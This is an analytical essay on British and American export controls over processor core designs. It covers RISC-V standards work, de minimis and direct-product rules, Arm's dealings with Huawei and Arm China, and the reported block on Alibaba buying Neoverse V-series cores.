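That September, Warner (2025) wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, and that these firms included Huawei and Phytium, which were already on the Entity List. He asked the Bureau to consider using its deemed-export powers when American firms contribute to projects with listed Chinese companies in governance roles. He also wanted it to identify such organisations and advise American companies on taking part in them. He didn't ask for controls on open source in general, and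 *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) encouraged the Bureau to keep most of it outside the rules.

No control specific to RISC-V appears to have followed by the start of December 2026. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman and a signatory of the 2023 letter, welcomed the government's November 2026 rule on AI chips for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". His statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) concerned access to AI chips and didn't mention RISC-V.

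### Could a control on participation work?

Engineers who work on a RISC-V standard do several things that export rules treat differently. They publish finished specifications and often discuss drafts in public, and American export rules don't apply to either. They may also exchange unpublished drafts with other members. Occasionally, an engineer might privately explain how her company builds a fast core, which 3E002 can cover.

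A new control could apply mainly to the unpublished drafts, but American rules have an exemption for them too. The exemption goes back to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and American companies became afraid to share information in standards groups that included Huawei. The government responded with a temporary licence that month and new rules in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In the 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the danger of losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology.

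The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* sets out three conditions for the exemption. The release must be for a standards-related activity, the information must be unlisted or in one of the permitted entries, and the group must have published the standard or intend to publish it. The permitted entries cover mostly low-level technology and some encryption, and 3E002 isn't among them. A draft RISC-V instruction would normally meet all three conditions, but the RTL for a fast vector unit would fail the second.

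Neither the step Baums described nor Warner's proposal would change much under these definitions. The Entity List restricts supplies of items subject to American rules, and a published specification is not subject to them. The Institute of Computing Technology, which leads XiangShan, has been on the list since December 2022, yet an American can still post improvements to the project in public. Deemed-export powers have the same limit because they cover only controlled technology and source code.

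The government could instead regulate what Americans do, regardless of what information they use. It already does this for some work on Chinese chip-making equipment, and CSET considers it the only clear option for RISC-V. The Bureau would have to add standards work to the activities it regulates and make an exception to its 2024 policy. The rule could also face a free-speech challenge, as American controls on encryption code did in the 1990s.

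The best argument for a rule about open standards is that 3E002 leaves out a lot of valuable expertise. Advice on branch prediction or caches can make a processor much faster at real programs without increasing its results per cycle, and Chinese engineers might learn some of it from American colleagues in working groups. But the same advice could pass between companies that use Arm or a private instruction set, so a rule about open standards would be an odd way to control it.

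A ban on American participation would probably do more to exclude American firms than to slow Chinese ones. CSET warned that start-ups might move abroad and that larger companies might go back to proprietary instruction sets. RISC-V International could carry on in Switzerland with its other members, and Chinese firms could still download every specification it published.

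## Which governments can require an export licence for the same design

Several governments can require an export licence for the same unpublished core. Suppose engineers in Cambridge and Texas jointly design a core that exceeds a limit in 3E002, and their firm sends it from Cambridge to a chip maker in Shanghai. Britain can require a licence because the files leave British territory, and the United States can require one if enough of the design is American. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, complying with either country's export law doesn't excuse the firm from complying with the other's. If both governments require a licence, a refusal from either stops the sale.

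### Britain and the place of export

British controls on listed designs depend on where the transfer starts and ends, regardless of where the engineers worked. If an employee in Cambridge emails a controlled core to Shanghai, the firm needs a British export licence even if its Texas office designed the whole core.

Britain loses most of its control over the core once the files arrive. If the chip maker in Shanghai passes the core to another Chinese company, nothing leaves Britain. The British government can attach conditions to the licence or ask the customer for a promise about how it will use the core. But if a foreign company breaks that promise, Britain can do little except refuse later licences.

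EU countries also control what leaves their territory. Arm has offices in France, according to The Register's *We can go our own Huawei!* (2019). If the French office sent a controlled core to Shanghai, the French authorities would decide whether to allow it. Arm couldn't avoid British control by sending the files through France, because the transfer from Cambridge to France is also an export. General licences cover many transfers between allies without a separate application, but they often exclude items the exporter knows are going elsewhere.

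### How American rules follow a design abroad

American export rules cover everything in the United States, including a British core whose files are on a server in Texas. They also cover all US-origin items anywhere in the world, so a core designed in Texas is still subject to them after it reaches Cambridge, England. Sending that core on to China is a "reexport", and passing it to a new user within China is an "in-country transfer". Either can need a licence.

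Whether an export subject to American rules needs a licence depends on the destination, the customer, the intended use and the control-list entry that covers the design.

The rules can also restrict who sees an American design inside a foreign office. Suppose a British firm has permission to receive a controlled core from Texas and employs a Chinese engineer in Cambridge. One exemption lets the firm show her the core if she is a permanent employee, has signed a confidentiality agreement, and has passed a check for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo. Regular travel to China counts as such a contact and is presumed to create a risk that the technology will leak. The firm also needs a security plan and records of its checks.

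The Bureau's rules on scope don't define "US origin" for a design by engineers in two countries. A core written entirely by the Texas office is clearly of US origin, but if that office wrote only some of the modules, the firm has to work out how much of the design is American.

### Calculating the American share

The United States introduced thresholds for American parts in foreign goods in March 1987. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, allies had strenuously objected to American control over goods with even trivial American content. A revision in 1996 extended the thresholds, now called *de minimis* limits, to software and technology. A foreign item falls under American rules because of its American content only if the controlled part of that content exceeds the limit. The limit is 25% of the item's value for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few, such as Iran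 and Cuba.

For a physical product, the calculation counts only the American parts that would need a licence to go to the same destination. If a British test instrument sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 of controlled American chips, its American content is 20%.

The technology used to design or produce a physical product doesn't count towards the product's American content either. If a foundry in Taiwan makes a chip from an entirely American core design, the design doesn't count, although other American rules may still apply to the chip.

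For a design, the content is the information. The limit applies to foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" controlled American technology. Suppose a core for a customer in China has a market value of $10 million. The Texas office wrote the vector unit, worth $2 million, and the branch predictor, worth $4 million. The Cambridge office wrote the rest.

The core's vector unit needs a licence whether "required" technology under 3E002 is read narrowly or broadly. The branch predictor doesn't increase the number of results per cycle, so it needs one only on the broad reading.

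| Reading of "required" | American content that counts | Share of the core's value | Do American rules cover the whole core? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | $2 million | 20% | No, if the firm has reported its calculation |
| Broad | $6 million | 60% | Yes |

If the share is above 25%, American rules cover the British parts of the core too. The exclusion also doesn't help a firm that sends the vector unit alone, because the unit is US-origin technology. An official might argue that a vector unit in its own files is still a separate American item even when the firm delivers it with the rest of the core.

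The prices are hard to establish because few firms sell a branch predictor separately, and a transfer between two offices of the same company may have no real price. The Bureau's guidelines call for a fair market price or, if there isn't one, a value reached by another reliable method, such as comparable sales or the cost of production. They allow projected values but don't mention royalties. If the firm expected another $10 million in royalties and added them to the core's value, the broad reading would give 30% instead of 60%. But some of those royalties would presumably be for the American parts, so the firm would have to increase the value of those parts too.

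Before relying on the exclusion for technology, the firm must send the Bureau a one-time report explaining its calculation. If it hears nothing within 30 days, it can go ahead unless the Bureau later objects. The government dropped this requirement for software but kept it for technology (Federal Register, 2008), so the firm must report only if its RTL counts as technology.

Encryption technology is an exception. If a foreign design for an encryption circuit includes any American technology controlled under 5E002, American rules apply however small the share.

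### Direct products of American technology

A foreign design that contains nothing American can still come under American rules if it is the "direct product", meaning the immediate result, of using certain American technology or software.

The oldest version of the rule concerns national security. It applies to a design that is itself under national security controls, is going to China or another listed destination, and is the direct product of certain US-origin technology or software. That technology or software must be of a kind that an exporter may supply only after the recipient has given a written assurance about its use. For example, if an American company taught a Cambridge firm a controlled method for designing vector units, and the firm used it to create a new core above the limit in 3E002, the core could need an American licence for China even if the firm copied no American code.

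Ordinary chip design software usually falls under a less sensitive entry, 3D991, which doesn't trigger that version. If it did, the United States could claim control over almost every fast core in the world, because American companies supply most of the leading design tools.

The versions for AI chips and for some companies on the Entity List do include 3D991. Suppose a British firm uses American tools to produce the layout of a data centre accelerator with a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,000. This is below the British limit of 6,000 but above the American limit of 4,800. The firm wouldn't need a British licence under the AI chip entry to send the layout to China, but it would probably need an American one.

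It is less clear how the rule applies to RTL. A program generates a layout or netlist, so either is easy to describe as a direct product of that program. Engineers write much of the RTL themselves and use American programs to simulate and check it, so it is debatable whether the RTL is a direct product of those programs. The case for a handwritten specification is weaker still.

The next table assumes that a firm sends a core above the limit in 3E002 to a Chinese customer under no special restrictions.

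| How the firm designed and sent the core | British licence? | American licence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed in Cambridge with ordinary American tools, sent from Cambridge | Yes | Usually not |
| Designed in Texas, sent from Cambridge | Yes | Yes |
| Designed in Cambridge, sent from a server in Texas | For the transfer to Texas, unless a general licence covers it | Yes |
| Designed in Cambridge, with 20% controlled American content, sent from Cambridge | Yes | No, if the firm has reported its calculation |
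| Designed in Cambridge with a controlled American method, sent from Cambridge | Yes | Probably |

Arm reports that it needs both British and American export licences to supply its Neoverse V series to customers in China, but it doesn't say which American rule applies. The simplest explanation is that Arm's American engineers designed much of the series.

### Arm and Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. The United States put both on the Entity List in May 2019. Arm halted relations with Huawei that month, according to the news site teiss. TechNode (2019) cites a BBC report that Arm told its staff in internal documents to stop working with Huawei. The United States gave Huawei a temporary reprieve, which was due to last until November.

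Arm's Chinese affiliate, Arm China, was the first to announce a change of position. On 25 September, TechNode reported that Arm would continue to supply Huawei. Counterpoint Research's *ARM Officially Announces It Will Continue to Supply Huawei and HiSilicon* (2019) quotes Arm China's marketing director, Liang Quan, as saying that Arm's technologies came from the UK. According to South China Morning Post's *UK chip software company ARM says it will keep working*, Arm China's then chief executive, Allen Wu, said the legal department had concluded that the v8 and v9 architectures came from the UK.

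Arm confirmed the decision on 25 October. Android Authority's *Huawei's next phones will be allowed to use next-gen Arm technology* (2019) reported that Arm had told Reuters v8 and v9 were "UK-origin technologies". Arm told The Register that a comprehensive review had found both architectures to be "of non-US origin" and that it had informed the appropriate US government offices. No US ruling endorsing Arm's review appears to be public.

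"Non-US origin" is the more useful phrase legally, because American rules would treat the architectures the same way if they came from France. British controls would apply to listed technology leaving Cambridge wherever it originated.

Huawei's listing covered everything subject to American rules, including information that was not on any control list, so the speed of a core made little difference. Even a slow core needed an American licence if it was designed in Texas, and a much faster core with no American connection needed at most a British one. The v8 specification was unlikely to fall under 3E002, but if it had been American, exporting it to Huawei would still have required a licence.

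The Register explains the decision by the *de minimis* limit, saying Arm had to show that the designs for Huawei didn't originate at its American facilities. That is broadly right, but the current guidelines count American content only if it would need a licence for China under the ordinary country rules, not merely because the customer is on the Entity List. American contributions to the v8 specification might therefore not have counted towards the limit, as long as they had become part of a foreign design. Engineers in Texas still couldn't have sent Huawei advice without a licence, because the advice would have been an export from the United States.

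Arm's statement covered only support for the two architectures, although The Register described it as allowing Arm to provide current and next-generation core designs. A core that engineers in Texas had designed to follow the v8 architecture could still be a US-origin item. Arm thus seems to have established that it could support Huawei's use of its instruction set, but not that it could supply every Arm core.

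In 2020, the United States added a direct-product rule aimed at Huawei and widened it a few months later. The current version includes 3D991, so it can cover designs and chips that other companies produce for Huawei with American tools. Even if Arm's v9 specification was entirely British, a layout based on it could come under American rules, and Huawei might be unable to find a foundry that could legally make the chip.

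The South China Morning Post reported that an Arm spokeswoman said at the launch of v9 in 2021 that Arm could license v9 to HiSilicon because American regulations didn't cover it. She also said it wasn't known whether Huawei had moved to license it. Her first statement is consistent with the view that a specification isn't a direct product of design software.

### Arm China and the customers behind it

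Most of Arm's Chinese customers obtain their design licences from Arm China, which has exclusive rights to sublicense certain Arm designs in the country. Arm China was Arm's largest customer in the year to March 2025, providing about 17% of its revenue.

Arm doesn't control Arm China. A company controlled by SoftBank, Arm's main shareholder, owns about 48% of Arm China, and Chinese investors own most of the rest. Arm's indirect stake is about 4.8%. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, sits on Arm China's board as SoftBank's appointee, but SoftBank can appoint only a minority of the directors.

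If Arm sends a core from Cambridge to Arm China, that transfer is itself an export, even if no chip maker has ordered the core, so Arm can't avoid the controls by leaving the final sale to Arm China. If Arm China only signs the contract and Arm sends the files directly to the chip maker, the export goes from Cambridge to the chip maker. In both cases, British officials would want to know who the end user is.

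When Arm China passes a core to a customer in Shenzhen, British law usually does not directly control that second transfer, but American law might. If the core is subject to American rules, the change of user is an in-country transfer, and Arm China could need a licence even though the files never leave China. Even a core below every performance limit could need a licence if the customer were on the Entity List.

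Arm relies largely on its contract to control what Arm China does with its designs. Arm China must protect the designs, may not develop its own microprocessor cores, and needs Arm's consent to develop other products derived from the designs. Arm can audit Arm China's compliance, but Arm China runs its own computer systems, and Arm says it has limited ability to monitor how Arm China protects the designs. Arm has also had trouble getting timely and accurate information from Arm China, although it believes it has resolved the underlying problems.

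This arrangement weakens the argument that design firms can easily keep track of their files. Arm may know exactly what it sent to Arm China but depend on Arm China to tell it who received the files afterwards. A British export licence for a named customer could reduce this problem, and Arm could send a sensitive core directly to that customer. But Arm warns that licensing designs to Chinese customers outside the agreement could damage its relationship with Arm China.

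### When governments reach different decisions

Governments can disagree about the customer and about whether 3E002 covers a core. For example, if Britain counted a fused multiply-add as one result and the United States counted it as two, a core with two 128-bit vector pipes would exceed the limit only under the American count.

One government can influence another's licensing decision. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Netherlands had licensed ASML, a Dutch company, to sell its most advanced lithography machine to a Chinese customer, then declined to renew the licence after American lobbying. American officials had checked whether they could block the sale themselves, but the machine's American content was below 25%, so they had to persuade the Dutch government instead.

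Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's information exchange, participating states report refusals to export listed dual-use items to non-participants such as China. They report totals twice a year for most items, but report each refusal within 60 days, and preferably within 30, for items on the Sensitive List. Processor technology was on that list in the early 2000s, but it isn't clear whether 3E002 still is.

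For sensitive items, a state is also supposed to notify the other members if it approves essentially the same transaction that another state refused within the previous three years. It has up to 60 days after the approval to do so. If Britain refused to let Arm send a core to a customer in Shanghai and France then allowed Arm's French office to send it, the customer could have the files weeks before Britain learned of the approval, and Britain couldn't get them back. Having to give notice might still discourage France from approving the sale.

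The EU has a stronger procedure. Before approving a sale, a member state must check whether another member state has refused essentially the same one. If so, it must consult that state. The state considering the sale can still grant the licence, but it has to explain its decision. Britain is no longer part of this system.

The United States sometimes uses its own jurisdiction to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. For certain lithography machines that will make advanced chips, it removes the *de minimis* limit unless the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. According to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, Japan added such equipment on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024. A country that adopts the control keeps the decision over its own exports, which the United States might otherwise make. The Bureau's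 rules contain no similar provision for processor cores under 3E002.

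## Arm's server cores and Chinese customers

The best-known sale that these controls seem to have stopped was to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not buy Arm's fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series, because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments wouldn't approve the export licences. Neither government appears to have commented publicly, so the evidence is mainly that report and what Arm has since told its investors.

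### Did Arm apply for a licence?

Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported the story with material from Reuters. People familiar with the matter said Arm expected both governments to refuse because the V series' performance was too high. The story covered the V1 and the newer V2. It was the first known time that Arm had decided it couldn't export its most advanced designs. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

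In this account, Arm made the decision itself. Arm "determined" that the governments would not approve the licences, and the account mentions no application or refusal. But it also describes Chinese companies as "blocked from purchasing" the cores, which could easily suggest that a government had turned Arm down. Later coverage has strengthened that impression. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* blames "sanctions" for Arm's inability to license the V3 to Chinese chip designers. Sanctions usually prohibit dealings with a particular country, company or person, whereas the control on the V series allows them with a government's permission.

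Arm may never have asked for an export licence, or it may have spoken informally to officials and found them discouraging, or started an application and withdrawn it. The published wording fits any of these much better than it fits a formal refusal, because a source who knew of a refusal would have had little reason to describe it as Arm's expectation.

A firm can have good reasons not to apply for a licence. Britain reports refusals to the other Wassenaar states, and American officials consider earlier refusals when they judge whether the parties to a sale are reliable. The customer also has to wait for a decision, which may be a refusal. But only an application could have told Arm for certain whether it would get a licence, and if it didn't apply, it gave up that chance. No published decision confirms its expectation of a refusal.

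### The American chip rules of October 2022

Rappler attributes the block to American and British controls connected with the Wassenaar list. It mentions the United States' rules on AI chips and supercomputers, published two months before the story, only as background.

The dates support this. The United States added 3E002's test of 64-bit results to its rules in November 2007, and Arm launched the V1 in 2021. On the most natural reading of the entry, the V1's design exceeded the limit from the start. The October 2022 rules were only American, and Britain had no comparable limit on AI chips until May 2025, yet Arm expected Britain to refuse a licence too.

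The limit for AI chips was also too high to affect an ordinary server processor. If Alibaba had designed a chip with 128 V2 cores running at 3 GHz, its total processing performance (TPP) would have been about 790, against the limit of 4,800, even if all four vector pipes in each core could start an 8-bit matrix instruction every cycle.

The rule on supercomputers could have mattered more. It required a licence to supply items for a supercomputer in China, even items below the other performance limits, if the supplier knew what they were for. The rules defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. But Alibaba mostly runs cloud services, and nothing in the published account suggests that it wanted the V series for a supercomputer.

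Arm needed a licence because of the older limit, but the new rules may have added to its pessimism about getting one. The United States had just restricted Chinese access to advanced computing, which gave Arm less reason to expect approval for its fastest server core.

### What Arm has told investors

Arm confirmed the main points of the story in its report to American investors for the year to March 2025, but did not make clear whether it had applied.

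| Point | Account of December 2022 | Arm's disclosure for the year to March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The V series needs American and British licences for China | Yes | Yes |
| The governments would refuse | Arm concluded that they would | Approval "unlikely" for certain Neoverse cores |
| Source of the limit | Controls connected with Wassenaar | American and British thresholds, with no entry named |
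| Customer | Alibaba | Customers in China generally |
| Formal application or refusal | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Arm says licences can be "challenging and unpredictable" to obtain because high-performance computing raises greater national security concerns and the governments have no defined response times. The same policies cover exports to some other countries that the United States suspects of supplying China, so a sale to a chip designer in a third country can raise similar problems.

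Customers took other cores below the limits, which Arm calls "a compelling solution", and it reports no material effect on its business.

These statements are good evidence of how Arm classifies its products, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. They are weaker evidence of what governments would do, because risk disclosures tend to be pessimistic and Arm had no obvious reason to tell investors that approval was likely if it had no plans to seek it.

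In its British annual report for the year to March 2026, Arm still describes the licences as difficult to obtain and the effect as not material. The passage on trade restrictions no longer names the V series, but the omission probably means very little. British annual reports usually describe risks more briefly, and Arm filed a separate Form 20-F for the same year on 26 May 2026.

Arm also warned in 2025 that Britain's new controls on advanced computing, which set a limit on chips' total processing performance (TPP), could harm its business. The problem with the V series predates those controls, because Arm already considered the series subject to British licensing.

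### How the governments would decide an application

A firm may still export a core that exceeds a limit if it gets a licence. The British and American governments apply different tests to licence applications, and neither has a general rule against exporting fast cores to China.

British officials assess each export licence application separately against the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which ministers set out in December 2021. The criteria cover Britain's international obligations, human rights, conflict inside the destination country, regional peace, the security of Britain and its allies, the buyer country's behaviour, the risk of diversion, and whether the purchase suits the buyer country's economic and technical capacity.

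For a server core going to Alibaba, the criteria on national security and diversion would probably matter most. Officials would ask whether the core could strengthen China's armed forces and whether Alibaba might pass it to someone else. They would also consider the risk of reverse engineering and unintended technology transfer. A customer with the core's RTL already has the design information that an engineer would try to recover by taking apart a finished chip, so a core licence is harder to approve than a sale of chips with the same core.

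Human rights could also be a concern, since a cloud company may provide computing for surveillance, but it would be hard to show that the extra speed of a V core made much difference to the surveillance.

The American policy for items under national security controls is more favourable to civilian buyers in China than Arm's disclosure might suggest. It favours approval if officials find that both the buyer and the use are civilian. There is a presumption of refusal if the item would make a material contribution to weapons systems. The officials consider, among other things:

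- whether the item suits its stated use
- how significant it would be for the country's weapons
- the parties' reliability and any military activities
- whether government policy encourages companies to divert civilian imports to military use
- how well the importing country enforces export controls

Alibaba could point out that it runs shopping sites and rents out servers. An official could answer that the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military, and that nobody can inspect what a customer does with RTL five years later. That answer, if accepted, would be a reason to refuse almost any Chinese customer. Arm may have had this in mind, but it is a judgement about the policy and doesn't follow from the policy's text.

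The reported explanation, that performance was "too high", makes sense under both systems if it means that a faster core would be more useful for weapons work. It makes less sense as the only reason. If a government did license the equally wide Cortex-X925 for Xiaomi's phone chip, licensing decisions must also depend on the customer and the product.

Arm's complaint about response times is only partly right. Britain has published targets for licence decisions, and the United States requires its agencies to resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the President. But the British targets are not deadlines, and the 90-day count can pause while American officials wait for more information, so a chip maker planning a product can't rely on a date. A sale that needs both licences has to wait for the slower government.

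### Revenue from China after the decision

China's share of Arm's revenue has fallen since the year the story appeared, but the amount has risen, according to Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (FRA:O9T)* (2026), a page of financial data. The percentages for the last three years in the table are Arm's own, and the one for the year to March 2022 was calculated from the two revenue figures.

| Year to March | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
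| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $476 million | $2.70 billion | 18% |
| 2023 | $657 million | $2.68 billion | 25% |
| 2024 | $697 million | $3.23 billion | 22% |
| 2025 | $749 million | $4.01 billion | 19% |

From 2023 to 2025, Arm's revenue from China grew by 14% while its total revenue grew by 50%. China's share fell because Arm grew faster elsewhere, especially in the United States. Export controls alone also don't explain the timing, because China's share was highest in the same financial year as the decision on Alibaba.

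Arm would have needed about $250 million more from China in the year to March 2025 to keep the country's share of its revenue at 25%. That amount does not measure what the control cost Arm, because the figures cover every product that Arm licenses, and phone chips alone provided about 46% of its royalties worldwide that year. The figures also include royalties from companies outside China that sell chips there. Arm attributes the 7% rise in Chinese revenue that year mainly to royalties, which come largely from designs it licensed years earlier.

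That delay limits what we can infer from "not material". A customer who licensed the V2 in late 2022 might have needed several years to design a chip and put it into production, so most of the lost royalties would have fallen after March 2025. Materiality also depends on Arm's size. Arm could fairly have called a $20 million loss immaterial, since it would have been half a percent of its revenue in that year, even though losing the core could have meant a slower chip for the customer.

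Arm does recognise a longer-term danger that Chinese companies will develop their own technology or use its competitors', and lists this among the things that could seriously reduce its revenue.

### The cores that Chinese firms could still license

Arm doesn't name the cores that Chinese customers took instead. They were probably from the N series, since the N2 and N3 stay within 3E002's limits on the most natural reading.

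Alibaba was already using the N2. In October 2021, more than a year before the newspaper story, it announced the Yitian 710, a server chip with 128 N2 cores. Amazon's Graviton3, from the same year, has 64 V1 cores. The comparison shows how much a designer can make up for a slower core by using more of them:

| Chip | Cores | 64-bit multiply-adds per core per cycle | Whole chip, per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
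| Alibaba Yitian 710 | 128 N2 | 4 | 512 |
| Amazon Graviton3 | 64 V1 | 8 | 512 |

Peak performance isn't all that matters, because some programs can't divide their work among twice as many cores, and extra cores take up space on the chip. But the simulations that most concern export-control officials, such as those for nuclear weapons, normally run on thousands of cores at once. Limiting each core does little to prevent them unless it also makes the whole machine much more expensive.

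For ordinary programs, the loss was probably small at first. When Arm introduced both cores in 2021, it said the V1 did about 50% more work per clock cycle than its previous server core, and the N2 about 40% more. By those figures, the V1 does only about 7% more work per cycle than the N2. Web servers and databases do few 64-bit vector calculations, so doubling the number of vector pipes wouldn't have helped them much. The gap between the N2 and the V2, a newer design, is probably wider.

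TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Arm introduced the Neoverse CSS N4, a new N-series subsystem with up to 128 cores on each die. If its cores still have two 128-bit vector pipes, two dies would complete 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, close to the 1,088 of Arm's 136-core AGI CPU. Arm presented the N4 at an event where it also highlighted several Chinese partners, but this doesn't show that it has offered the N4 to Chinese chip designers.

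### What Chinese companies designed themselves

Chinese companies have also built server processors without licensing a finished core from Arm. Most of this work began before the Alibaba decision.

| Date | Development |
| --- | --- |
| January 2019 | Huawei announces the Kunpeng 920, a 64-core server chip with its own cores based on Arm's instruction set |
| July 2019 | Alibaba announces the XuanTie 910, a RISC-V core |
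| October 2021 | Alibaba announces the Yitian 710, with Arm's N2 cores |
| December 2022 | The Financial Times reports that Alibaba can't buy the V series |
| March 2025 | Alibaba begins delivering the XuanTie C930, a RISC-V core for servers |

Alibaba had been designing RISC-V cores for more than three years when the story appeared. The C930 came afterwards, so losing the V series could have encouraged Alibaba to aim at servers or to spend more on the project. The C930 could also have been the next step in a plan that Alibaba would have followed even without export controls, because RISC-V saves royalties and gives the company more control over its designs.

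Huawei is even weaker evidence that 3E002 had an effect. It had its own server cores before the US added it to the Entity List, and the Entity List restrictions were much broader than 3E002.

Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba's chief executive had called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. That claim doesn't show whether Alibaba could replace a V-series core, because a server processor has to run operating systems, databases and other general programs. A company that is good at designing AI chips may still want to buy server cores.

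### Is there evidence of delay?

No published evidence appears to show that losing access to the V series delayed a Chinese server chip. The public record doesn't include a cancelled project, a statement from Alibaba that it had to redesign a chip, or a careful comparison with similar companies that could still get the core, any of which might be convincing. But companies seldom announce projects they abandon, so a delay or cancellation could have gone unreported.

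Alibaba's business hasn't obviously suffered. Chan reports that revenue from its AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the year to the July–September quarter of 2026, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). But Alibaba might have grown faster or spent less with better processors. It can also buy finished server chips from Intel and AMD, so being refused a core design didn't necessarily leave it short of computing power.

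If Alibaba took a long time to replace the Yitian 710, it would be hard to attribute the delay to the control on cores, because the American foundry rule of January 2025 could also have caused it. The Yitian 710 has about 60 billion transistors, twice the rule's basic limit. A foundry making a successor with as many transistors would have needed an export licence unless Alibaba had approved or authorised status, whether the chip had N cores, V cores or RISC-V cores.

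The November 2026 rule extended this problem to Chinese designers' smaller chips and, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the worldwide reach of the direct-product rule for advanced computing. A delay that starts in 2025 or 2026 could therefore be due much more to manufacturing than to Arm. Alibaba may also have moved engineers and money from server processors to AI chips as demand for AI grew.

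The control most likely affected Alibaba's choices, since it removed a product that Alibaba reportedly wanted. Its effect on what Alibaba's servers could do was probably modest, at least in the early years, because the N2 was nearly as fast as the V1 for ordinary programs, Alibaba could put more cores on a chip, and Intel and AMD were still selling to it. The effect would have been larger for a customer that needed fast vector calculations on each core and wanted to design the whole chip itself.

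### Finished V3 cores in China

Since 2026, Chinese companies have had another way to get a V-series core, as part of the AGI CPU. Ma (2026), in *UK chip giant Arm to sell its first in-house chip in China*, quotes Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, as expecting demand in China to be "just as strong" as elsewhere. Haas also said the chip was eligible for sale there, which is the closest Arm has come to saying publicly how it classifies the chip. He didn't name a control-list entry or give a calculation.

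TechNode reports that Volcano Engine, the cloud division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, plans to use the chip for "sandboxes", isolated environments where AI agents can run programs without affecting other systems. Running sandboxes depends more on handling many ordinary programs at once than on 64-bit arithmetic, so ByteDance may have little interest in the feature that puts the V3's design over the limit.

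A very large order could still raise a problem under the American rule on supercomputers. Each AGI CPU has a theoretical peak of about 8.05 teraflops, so roughly 12,400 of them would reach 100 petaflops. Tom's Hardware describes a liquid-cooled Supermicro system that holds 336 of the chips. Thirty-seven of these systems would be enough, and they would easily fit in the space the rule specifies. However, a cloud provider's servers might not count as one supercomputer, since they might never work on the same problem.

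In an interview with Cherney, in *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*, Haas said it would be nearly impossible for governments to close this route by setting a new limit for finished server chips. Processors like Arm's are very widely used, and he argued that officials couldn't set thresholds for performance and memory bandwidth as they had for Nvidia's AI chips, because "they would have to limit everything."

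Haas has an interest in the answer, because Arm had just doubled its forecast of demand for the chip to $2 billion over two financial years. He also overstates the technical difficulty. Governments had a speed limit for ordinary processors until the early 2000s, and a limit on the number of 64-bit results per chip would take a few lines to write.

His practical point is stronger. A limit low enough to cover the AGI CPU would also cover many Intel and AMD server processors, some of which have higher peak 64-bit performance. Officials would have to license sales to banks, hospitals and online shops to control the few buyers that worried them. They dropped the old limit for much the same reason, and the market for these chips is now far larger.
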